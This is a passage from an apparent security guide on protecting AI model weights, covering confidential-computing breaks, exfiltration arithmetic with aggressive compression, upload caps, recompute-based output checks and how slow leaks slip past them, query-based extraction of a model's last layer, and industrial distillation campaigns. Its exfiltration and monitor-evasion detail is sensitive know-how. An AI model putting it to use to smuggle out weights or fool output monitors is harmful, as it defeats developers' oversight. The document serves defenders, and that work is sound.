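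In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected users. The blogger's summary of the August report appears to describe the same incident. According to that summary, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key, and the model was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, closed the route the same day and says nobody accessed the weights. The intruders could use the model while the key worked but had no copy of it, so a threat map should record this as unauthorised use rather than weight theft. Someone with long enough access might still train an imitation on the outputs.

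None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an outside hacker copying a frontier developer's closely held weights. In a threat map, leaks by trusted recipients and theft of trade secrets and training data count as realized threats, because they have already happened. Remote theft of guarded weights is better classed as feasible, and real attacks on other valuable files support that rating. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, since weight theft is easy to miss and victims have reasons to keep quiet.

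### Protecting weights while the model runs

A company can encrypt weights on a drive and on the network, but it must decrypt them to run the model. An administrator who controls the machine could ordinarily read them from its memory while the model runs.

*Confidential computing* is a hardware defence against this. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Before the owner sends any weights, the chip produces a signed statement of which software is running in the protected area (attestation). The owner's server checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if the software is the approved version. The weights are then readable inside the protected area, but the host's administrators can't see them. Intel and AMD sell processors with this feature, and Nvidia offers a version for its AI chips.

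Researchers have broken confidential computing with cheap equipment. In *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues built a $50 device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and defeats protections from Intel and AMD. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment costing under $1,000 to observe traffic to newer memory chips and recover the secret keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the owner's server would send it the weights. The researchers showed that the problem also undermines Nvidia's protection, which relies on attestation from the main processor.

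Both attacks require someone to open the server and fit hardware, which chip makers generally don't promise that confidential computing will stop. It therefore protects well against a dishonest administrator at a keyboard but poorly against one with access to the racks. A state would try to recruit someone with that access, so a developer who wants level 4 also needs guards, cameras and inspections in the data centre. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, today's top AI data centres are vulnerable to both model theft and cheap sabotage, and the largest ones under construction probably are too.

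An attacker may also be able to learn weights without reading memory. A chip's power use, timing and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes, and a *side-channel attack* uses those variations to infer the numbers. In *BarraCUDA* (2025), Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from neural networks running on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers common in robots, by measuring the boards' electromagnetic emissions. This took laboratory equipment and many measurements. Recovering all 7 billion weights of the warehouse model this way would be far more work, and a thief who has the robot in a workshop has easier options.

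### Weights on machines that an attacker can buy

A robot's owner has unlimited private access to the copy of the weights inside it. Phones offer the best evidence of what happens then, because app makers have shipped models to customers for years. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found that 41% of those that ran a model on the phone did not protect it at all. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the apps that did use protection or encryption, with simple methods that monitored the app as it ran. App makers may have improved their protection since then, but the device still has to decrypt the model to use it, which gives an attacker who owns the device a chance to copy it.

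The warehouse company can make theft harder. It can encrypt each drive with a key held in the robot's security chip, so that a drive is useless once someone removes it. The chip should release the key only after checking that the robot started with approved software. Each robot should have its own key, so that a thief who extracts one can't decrypt the other robots' drives. Technicians should wipe robots before selling them or sending them for repair.

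None of these protections would stop a well-equipped laboratory with a stolen robot from obtaining the weights. The only complete protection is to keep the weights off the robots and run the model on a server, but then an arm may get its next movement late or not at all when the network fails. For this company, keeping a fine-tuned public model secret would not justify a new danger to workers. The company should record in the map that a determined buyer or thief can obtain the weights, and should avoid putting anything in them that must stay secret, such as a customer's confidential floor plans.

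### Whether level 5 is attainable

Developers of frontier models can't accept losing their weights so easily. People disagree about how far these developers should go to prevent theft. The answer depends on whether anyone can stop a top-priority operation by a strong state, and on how much the extra security would slow research.

One reason to try is that most uses of weights don't require anyone to read the whole file, as RAND points out. A developer can let staff and customers send inputs and receive outputs through a narrow interface, and keep the file on machines that few people can reach. Anthropic's February report lists versions of Claude that already run in Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret US government work, where users need security clearances and accredited networks. This shows that a developer can serve a commercial model under strict isolation, though accreditation for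 government secrets doesn't prove level 5 security.

Research is harder to isolate than serving because engineers need more than a narrow interface to train new versions, compare checkpoints and study what goes on inside a model. Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access. Mehta writes that these steps could slow the improvement of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to conflict even more with productivity, because the restrictions have to cover people's conversations and travel. They also think some measures at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without government help.

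According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic's August report gives three reasons to expect that protecting weights will become harder. New data centres with uneven security add places to attack. Models improve faster than defences do, and so do the attackers who use them. As developers close other ways to get at a model's abilities, such as training an imitation on its outputs, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

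The sceptics are probably right that developers won't reach level 5 soon. They would have to defeat a thousand specialists with years to work, and attacks on confidential computing show that one of the main hardware protections for level 5 is weaker than its designers hoped. But that is a poor reason to stay at level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says the companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. A developer could begin by isolating its strongest finished models, which need little flexible access, and leave smaller experiments under looser rules. Secure buildings, vetted staff and checked supply chains take years to set up, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any organisation that might need them to start planning now.

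## Calculating how long it takes to copy weights out

Moving stolen data out of its owner's systems is called exfiltration. Model weights are large files, so sending them over a network takes time, during which the defender can notice the theft. The calculation below starts when an attacker has broken into a server and can read the weights. It doesn't apply to someone who physically steals a drive.

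### The estimate

The time depends on the size of the model (M), the factor by which the attacker compresses it (c) and the amount of data the attacker can send per day without being noticed (B). The number of days is:

T = M ÷ (c × B)

This formula corrects one in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which defines c as the reduction in size but multiplies by it instead of dividing. Taken literally, the paper's formula would make the theft take 16 times as long after a 16-fold compression. The paper's calculations are correct because they use 1/32 for a 32-fold compression.

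If the defender has a chance p of detecting the attacker on any given day, the attacker stays undetected for one day with probability 1 − p and for all T days with probability (1 − p)^T.

Suppose a developer's model weights take up 1,000 GB, and its servers send customers 1,000 GB of replies a day. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would need one day to copy the weights out. If the developer's output checks leave only 0.5% of the traffic usable, the attacker can send 5 GB a day and needs 200 days. Compressing the weights 16-fold leaves 62.5 GB to send, which takes 12.5 days at that rate.

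| Case | Data to send | Usable per day | Time | Chance of escaping detection, p = 1% | Chance of escaping detection, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No output checking | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 99% | 99.9% |
| Output checking | 1,000 GB | 5 GB | 200 days | 13% | 82% |
| Output checking, weights compressed 16-fold | 62.5 GB | 5 GB | 12.5 days | 88% | 99% |

Brown and colleagues assume p = 0.1% because they expect attackers to adjust their activity to stay hidden. This is a guess, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. The defender can also use the formula to calculate how good its monitoring has to be. A 90% chance of catching the thief requires p of about 1.1% if the theft takes 200 days, but about 17% if it takes 12.5 days.

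The formula also treats p as fixed, although an attacker who sends more each day is presumably easier to spot, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. The results are good enough to compare defences but not to guarantee a specific number of days.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies already compress models by up to about four times to run them more cheaply. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to work well straight away. A thief can compress the weights more, accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

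Brown and colleagues tested this on two open language models whose weights normally take 16 bits each. They replaced groups of weights with references to a short list of typical values, then retrained the damaged models. The table gives the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%. Retraining is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

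| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Original score | Score after repair | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 | 1 billion tokens |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 | 1 billion tokens |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 | 1 billion tokens |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 | 50 million tokens |
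| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 | 50 million tokens |
| 7 billion weights | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 | 50 million tokens |

The smaller model recovered almost fully at 1.15 bits per weight, which the researchers round up to 16-fold compression. A model with random weights scored only 25.6 after the same retraining, so the retraining didn't simply teach the smaller model the answers. But the repaired model was clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text, so the test score somewhat overstates its quality.

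The larger model lost 22 points at a milder compression. It also had only a twentieth of the retraining, so the experiment can't show whether its size or the limited retraining caused the loss. A thief who stole a frontier model could probably do much more retraining than either model received.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might compress 160-fold, based on the small average difference between the original and compressed weights. They did not repair the compressed model or test what it could do, and a small average error doesn't guarantee a working model. In the example, 160-fold compression would cut the copying time from 200 days to 1.25 days. A defender should plan for 16-fold compression and treat 160-fold as a possibility that nobody has demonstrated.

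Making weights harder to compress has so far done little to slow copying. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression and made it 3–10% harder to compress, which would extend a 12.5-day transfer to less than 14 days.

### Capping outgoing traffic

The most dependable defence is a limit on the total data that leaves the servers holding the weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that an attacker can't steal more than 10 GB if only 10 GB leaves the data centre. This holds however clever the attacker is, provided the limit covers every connection and the attacker can't change it.

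Capping uploads is difficult because a popular service has to send a lot of data. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, made an early case for caps. He argued that the text a developer's best model produces over its whole life might total no more than a few hundred or thousand times the model's own size, and possibly much less. He called this ratio his main uncertainty. He estimated a 25% chance or so that the idea would cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that limiting uploads and compressing replies would at least be a useful line of defence.

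When Anthropic announced its limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025, it expected to lower them "over time" until stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, so they were not yet low enough to do that. It also found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data moved out of its systems, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions.

The time needed to copy weights out depends as much on what the service sends as on how many people use it. Brown and colleagues estimate the traffic for a 3.6 TB model, assuming an attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data they receive. If users receive only text, copying the weights would take 6,000 days uncompressed, or 188 days with 32-fold compression, on their figures. If each user also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days uncompressed and less than 4 days compressed. Adding half an hour of speech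 per user per day reduces them to 6 days and about 4.5 hours. A developer should therefore generate images and speech on separate machines where it can, so that the server holding the language model's weights sends only text.

The developer can also compress the text it sends. If the sender and receiver both have the same small language model, the sender needs to transmit only what that model would not have predicted. Rinberg and colleagues used this method to shrink chatbot replies to about 9% of their original size with no loss of text. In the example, the developer could then cap traffic at 90 GB a day instead of 1,000, and copying the uncompressed weights would take 11 days instead of one. But a thief who compresses the weights 16-fold would still finish in less than a day.

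Much tighter caps reduce quality. In another experiment, Rinberg and colleagues let a strong model answer only ten yes-or-no questions from a weaker one. The weaker model solved 23–72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved before on easier tests, and 7–38% on harder ones. Much of the gain on the easier tests came from the weaker model checking its own work, since it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. Few customers would accept this limit for everyday use, but it might suit a model too dangerous to serve in any other way.

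The warehouse company's update server should send weights only to an approved list of robots. It already sends out 200 copies of the weights with each update, so one stolen copy would add only 0.5% to the traffic, and a volume cap would not catch it. A volume cap does suit the training machine, which has little reason to send anything to the internet. With a cap of 100 MB a day, copying out the 14 GB file would take 140 days, or about 9 days after 16-fold compression.

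### Checking outputs by recomputing them

A cap can't close the channel that customers use, because the server has to send them replies. An attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. In November 2025, researchers proposed a way to limit how much hidden data such replies can carry.

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the server should pick the same tokens. A second, trusted server can therefore recompute a reply and compare the two versions.

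Even honest servers don't match perfectly. Chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, which occasionally changes the token chosen when two are nearly tied. In the researchers' tests on open models, more than 98% of tokens matched. The checker calculates how likely each remaining difference is to come from rounding and flags the unlikely ones. An attacker can therefore alter few tokens without being flagged. The researchers calculated that, for one 30-billion-weight model, these tokens could carry less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, which accounts for the 200-fold slowdown in the example.

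Checking a reply takes less server time than generating it because the second server already has the whole reply and can process all its tokens at once. The second server also needs to check only a sample. If an attacker has altered 1% of replies, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered reply.

The guarantee depends on a good deal of trust:

- The checking server must be free of the attacker, even though it holds another copy of the weights and so becomes a target itself.
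- The logs must contain every prompt, reply and seed exactly as the server sent or used them.
- The attacker must not be able to predict which replies the checker will pick, or influence the random numbers.
- No other route out, such as an engineer's connection, can carry much data.

If an attacker has taken over the whole network, the developer can't assume any of this. The checking server should therefore have separate administrators and very little outgoing traffic of its own.

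The 0.5% figure may also be optimistic. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker who chooses the prompts can double the amount that gets through, which reduces the slowdown to about 100-fold. Copying the weights in the example would then take a little over 6 days instead of 12.5.

### False alarms and slow leaks

The proposal gives the false-alarm rate as below 0.01% in one place and as about 0.01% in another. The second wording is safer, but it matters more that the rate applies to each token, because a busy service produces billions of them.

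Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested this by taking 250 honest replies from each of four open models and resampling them into 1,000 streams per model. One model's replies contained 52,367 tokens, so a false-flag rate of 0.01% per token would produce about five false flags. When the alarm was set to go off at the first flagged token, 98.4% of that model's honest streams triggered it, as did every honest stream from the other three. These results fit a rate of about 0.01%, but they also show that an alarm set this way would be unusable. The original proposal had left operators to decide how to combine flags, so sounding the alarm at the first one was only one possible choice, though an obvious one.

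Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use a running score that starts at 1. The score can rise when a reply contains a difference that rounding rarely causes, and can fall when it doesn't. The researchers measure how often honest replies contain such differences and set the size of each step so that honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a score ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. They allow another 0.5% for the chance that they underestimated how often honest replies contain these differences, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

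This bound holds only if the developer measured the honest rate on a clean server, with the same model, hardware and mix of prompts as in normal use. The developer may have to measure the rate again if any of these change.

The new method raised no false alarms in the test. When the attacker did not know the seed, it caught the leak in every stream, typically within 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knew the seed and leaked data slowly was much harder to catch. On one model the method caught every stream leaking 0.026 bits per token, but on another it missed every stream leaking 0.030. The streams ended after 250 replies, so longer monitoring might have caught some of the leaks it missed.

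Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that such rates may be slow enough to delay the theft of a whole model. That depends on the size of the service and on compression. A token can carry at most about 17 bits, so a leak of 0.030 bits per token uses about 0.18% of the maximum, or 1.8 GB a day in the example. If the attacker could use every reply, copying the uncompressed model would take about 560 days, but copying a model compressed 16-fold would take 35. Small secrets are more exposed. At the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen ordinary replies, so keys should never be on a server that answers customers.

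Output checking is worthwhile for a developer that serves a valuable model to the public and has already capped its other traffic. The warehouse company doesn't serve a model to the public, so it can leave output checking out.

### Watermarks in the weights

A forensic watermark can help the owner trace a stolen copy, though it does not slow the theft. The owner makes tiny changes to many weights in a secret pattern that encodes a short message, such as the date and the server that held the copy. Anyone who later finds the weights can send them to the owner, who uses the pattern to read the message.

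Brown and colleagues put a 128-bit message into one layer of a model in about a tenth of a second. They then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens and could still read the message without error. They consider watermarking the most attractive of the defences they tried because it is effective and requires few resources.

Watermarking certainly takes few resources, but their evidence that it works doesn't cover the theft they describe. They did not test whether the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it or compression, which replaces nearly every weight with an approximation and could easily erase tiny changes. Their own repairs of compressed models used 50 million to 1 billion tokens, at least 40 times as much training as the watermark went through. Even an intact watermark is useful only if the owner can obtain the stolen weights, and a thief who runs the model privately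 may never release them.

The warehouse company could still benefit from watermarking, because someone who copies a 14 GB file from a robot has little reason to compress it. A different watermark on each robot would show which robot a copy came from. Each robot's file would have its own hash, so the company would have to record 200 expected hashes per release instead of one. It should also run its safety tests on the watermarked weights, since those weights will control the arms.

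## Judging how much of a model can be copied through its outputs

A paying customer without access to the weights file can still learn about a model from its answers. With enough queries, a customer may be able to calculate the exact weights in a small part of the model. A rival can also use distillation, which means saving the answers and training another model on them to roughly imitate what the whole model can do.

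### Calculating weights from answers

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of weights from commercial language models by sending them queries (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They had OpenAI's permission, and the method depended on features that OpenAI and Google have since restricted.

A language model first turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list, h, is the model's width. The last layer then multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

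scores = W × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The smallest version of LLaMA, for example, turns 4,096 hidden numbers into 32,000 scores, so the scores can't all vary independently. In a tiny model with two hidden numbers and three possible tokens, each answer is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one flat plane. Anyone who collects enough points can find the plane and infer from its two dimensions that the model has two hidden numbers.

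In a large model too, once someone has collected h independent lists of scores, every further list is a combination of those, apart from rounding errors. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of independent lists stopped rising at 2,048. Anyone who has collected the lists can also use them to calculate W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. In the tiny model, this means knowing where the plane lies but not which axes the developer used.

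Commercial services showed customers probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but also let them raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used both features to work out the scores that were not shown. Recovering the whole last layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, for about $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

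OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One fix is to stop customers from requesting scores and adjusting them in the same query, which makes the attack ten times as expensive. A provider can also add noise to the scores or replace score adjustments with a list of forbidden tokens, but each change makes the interface less useful to customers.

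The last layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA, it has about 131 million of the 7 billion weights, just under 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, because the model's calculations are not linear there, and they knew of no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. Older attacks could recover entire networks, but only small ones of a simple type. On this evidence, a threat map should list recovery of the last layer as demonstrated on real systems, but should not assume that queries can reveal all the weights of a large commercial model.

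### Training a rival on the answers

Distillation doesn't require access to the original model's weights. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, defines it neutrally as prompting one model to produce training data for another. The developer sends prompts to a "teacher" model, saves the answers and fine-tunes a "student" model to predict them token by token. The student has different weights and may be much smaller, but it acquires some of the teacher's abilities. It may not acquire the teacher's safeguards, which is the main safety concern in the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers.

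The most valuable output is often the reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before it answers. A trace includes abandoned approaches and corrections, so a student model can learn how to solve a problem as well as the answer. Providers therefore usually hide the raw trace and show customers a summary.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six China-based companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness",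 a weaker claim than state direction, for which SecureWorld notes they offer no direct evidence.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, has figures for individual campaigns against Claude. It attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies "with high confidence" and gives the number of exchanges for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals, with May to July counted as 92 days.

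| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two companies are SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company, and Anthropic concludes that it did so to collect its customers' exchanges with those models.

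The total for the five companies is about 190 million exchanges. In February, Anthropic reported just over 16 million for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. The campaigns may not have grown twelvefold, because the two reports cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting them. Outsiders can't see the account records behind either total, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

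An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot sent some of its own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, almost 300,000 times in ten days. Anthropic says that DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers' requests. The relayed data included live passwords and surveillance records, which those customers had never agreed to send to Anthropic. If the warehouse company uses a cheap language model to read delivery notes, its threat map should include the possibility that the model's supplier passes the notes to someone else.

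Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity in a campaign against its models on 1 July. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when it says it stopped the operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the users got its models to reproduce reasoning that should have stayed hidden, without breaking its encryption or reaching stored conversations. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but published no technical evidence for this.

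Another flaw in OpenAI's handling of reasoning records became public in October. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reports that the security firm Xint found it in August, in a feature that condenses long conversations. Xint could extract raw reasoning at every reasoning setting it tested. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint argued that the flaw made large-scale distillation possible, but it did not report training a model on the reasoning, so we can't tell from its work how much a rival could have gained.

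### Measuring the danger

A provider can count the exchanges a rival has collected, but the count doesn't measure how much the rival's model has improved. To estimate that, the provider can carry out the distillation itself. It trains a student model on a fixed number of its own transcripts, then compares the student's test scores with those of the same model without that training. Repeating this with different numbers of transcripts shows roughly how many a rival would need for a worrying gain.

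Anthropic has done such research and found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, data analysis, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the transcripts contain little about those subjects. A provider that watches only for dangerous prompts would miss this kind of distillation. Anthropic's account of the campaigns doesn't give the number of transcripts used in that research or the size of the gains, so other providers can't use it to set a threshold for an alarm.

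Lambert's *How distillation is used today* puts the datasets for this kind of fine-tuning at around a million prompts with high-quality answers. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so it could have passed a million in just over eight hours. At Xiaomi's average rate, reaching a million would have taken 50 days. These times are rough lower limits, because some exchanges are useless for training and a long task can take many exchanges.

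How much of a model can be copied depends on the type of transcript collected as well as the number. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes an OpenAI experiment in which student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better on coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries. A provider should therefore count leaked traces separately from ordinary answers and set a lower limit for them.

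The warehouse company could apply the same method if it offered its picking model to other warehouses over the internet. A customer who recorded the camera images and arm movements for about 50,000 successful picks, the number the company used, might have enough data to train a competing model. The company could test this by fine-tuning the public base model on recordings of its own robots and measuring how many of the resulting model's picks succeed.

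### Defences and the evidence for them

Identity checks make accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. It has published no figures on how many distillers this stops. Its cases suggest that a determined company can work around account controls. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Resellers also use credentials stolen from real businesses, which would pass many checks.

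Rate limits, which cap how much each account can use, are easy to set up but do little against a campaign spread across thousands of accounts. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day each at their peak, which a limit might catch. The accounts that relayed Moonshot's customers averaged fewer than six requests a day, and the suspicious OpenAI users sent about two. A limit strict enough to stop these low-volume accounts would make the service useless for everyone else.

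Providers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts. The three US agencies advise them to compare payment details, timing and behaviour, and to flag new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately. Anthropic tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against the whole group. Anthropic and OpenAI have both uncovered large campaigns, which is reasonable evidence that pattern detection finds them, but there is less evidence that it finds them early. OpenAI took about four weeks to stop the July campaign, and the agencies say MiniMax once redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Pattern detection may also miss companies like SenseTime, because the transcripts they buy can come from people using Claude for ordinary work.

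Summarising or hiding the reasoning has better experimental support. The student experiment suggests that summaries are less useful to a copier. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes several layers of defence. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. The improvement may be smaller against methods that the testers did not think of.

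Even with a 0.2% success rate, an attacker succeeds about once in 500 attempts and can then repeat whatever worked. Anthropic describes a case in which a company tried more than 12,000 different requests to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A provider should therefore also measure how quickly it detects and blocks a technique after the first success.

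O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning because honest customers pay for it and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. For a company whose software agents can delete files or move goods, an early warning may matter more than the provider's protection against copying. Summaries of the reasoning preserve some of that warning, but customers can't tell what they leave out.

The most disputed defence is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. The agencies recommend it because a distiller who knows about the change can switch accounts. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers, with no way to know. Anthropic had already tried hidden limits on its Fable 5 model, and researchers complained that the limits could distort evaluations. It apologised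 in June, as WinBuzzer (2026) reports, and now visibly passes suspected distillation requests to a less capable model. Visible limits are easier for attackers to probe, but they are better for any model used in safety work, because an engineer who unknowingly tests a weakened model may draw the wrong conclusion about the real one.

Strong protection on one model can also push attackers towards another. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities after safeguards degraded the results, then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A provider should also protect its older models while they have abilities worth copying.

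### Whether distillation is theft

Chinese officials reject the accusations. Embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In April, the embassy dismissed similar White House claims as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, The Next Web reports, so there is no detailed public reply to the figures.

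Others accept that the campaigns happened but question the word "theft". Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and some let others distil them too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over training on copyrighted work. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the US government has extended an older story about stolen intellectual property to distillation, which prepares the way for export controls and sanctions on models.

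The comparison with copyright has some force, because a developer that trains on other people's writing without permission is in a weak position to claim that learning from its own model's writing is always theft. But it doesn't excuse the way these campaigns reportedly obtained access. Just Security treats the fraudulent accounts, evasion and deliberate circumvention of defences as adversarial, not distillation itself. The theft of payment cards and access keys harms their owners whether or not the law protects model outputs. A threat map can avoid the dispute over whether distillation is theft by recording "unauthorised distillation" and noting which contract terms or laws the access broke.

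### How much of a rival's ability it explains

In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September advisory adds that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model leaves out the cost of distilled data. That is a fair criticism of the figure, but it doesn't show how much of V3's ability came from distillation.

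Lambert thinks the effect is real but shrinking. He says distillation is most useful early in fine-tuning, when it gives a model its first examples in an area where American developers are far ahead. A developer then has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. As developers have expanded that later stage, the examples copied at the start account for less of the final performance. The strongest model is often not the best one to distill, so a company may gain as much from an open model that it can use freely.

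The agencies say that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. Anthropic's report gives him some support. Only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, not Moonshot. Lambert's claim that very few samples were used for reinforcement learning is weaker, because he wrote before Anthropic published its much larger September figures.

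Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that even a modest gain can grow, because a company that copies today's abilities has a better starting point for developing its next models, especially as AI takes over more of the research. According to Anthropic's report, Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study model designs, and Zhipu used it to grade and filter training data. This help with development may have been worth as much as the copied answers, but a student model's test scores would not capture it.

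Companies would be unlikely to maintain thousands of false accounts for data they found useless, so the campaigns are good evidence that distillation helps, though poor evidence of how much. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without the copied transcripts, and only the accused companies have both the models and the full set of transcripts.

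## Checking that weights have not been tampered with

Unlike theft and distillation, tampering changes what the owner's model does, which makes it the greater danger for a warehouse company with 200 robots. An attacker could alter the company's weights in the public repository it downloads from, on the training machine, on the update server or in the memory of a computer running the model. These routes leave different traces, so a check that catches one kind of tampering can miss another.

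### Files that run code when someone opens them

Some of the file formats that hold model weights can also hold instructions. Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save models, stores a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call almost any function on the computer. Opening a malicious file runs the attacker's program before the model has processed anything. Testing the model wouldn't help, because the weights in such a file may be good. Microsoft (2026) treats such files as ordinary malware and recommends malware scanning as part of the first line of defence. A scanner can read the list of steps without carrying them out and look for functions that no model needs, such as one that starts another program.

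The number of malicious model files depends heavily on how "malicious" is defined. Protect AI, a security firm that scans the Hugging Face repository, had checked 4.47 million versions of models by April 2025 and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Many of those may be harmless, since a legitimate model can use a function that an attacker could abuse. JFrog, another security firm, counted only models with a harmful payload in early 2024 and found about 100. Scanners can also miss malicious models, as in February 2025, when the security firm ReversingLabs reported two that Hugging Face's own scanner had not flagged. These counts are old, but they are enough to class the attack as realized in a threat map.

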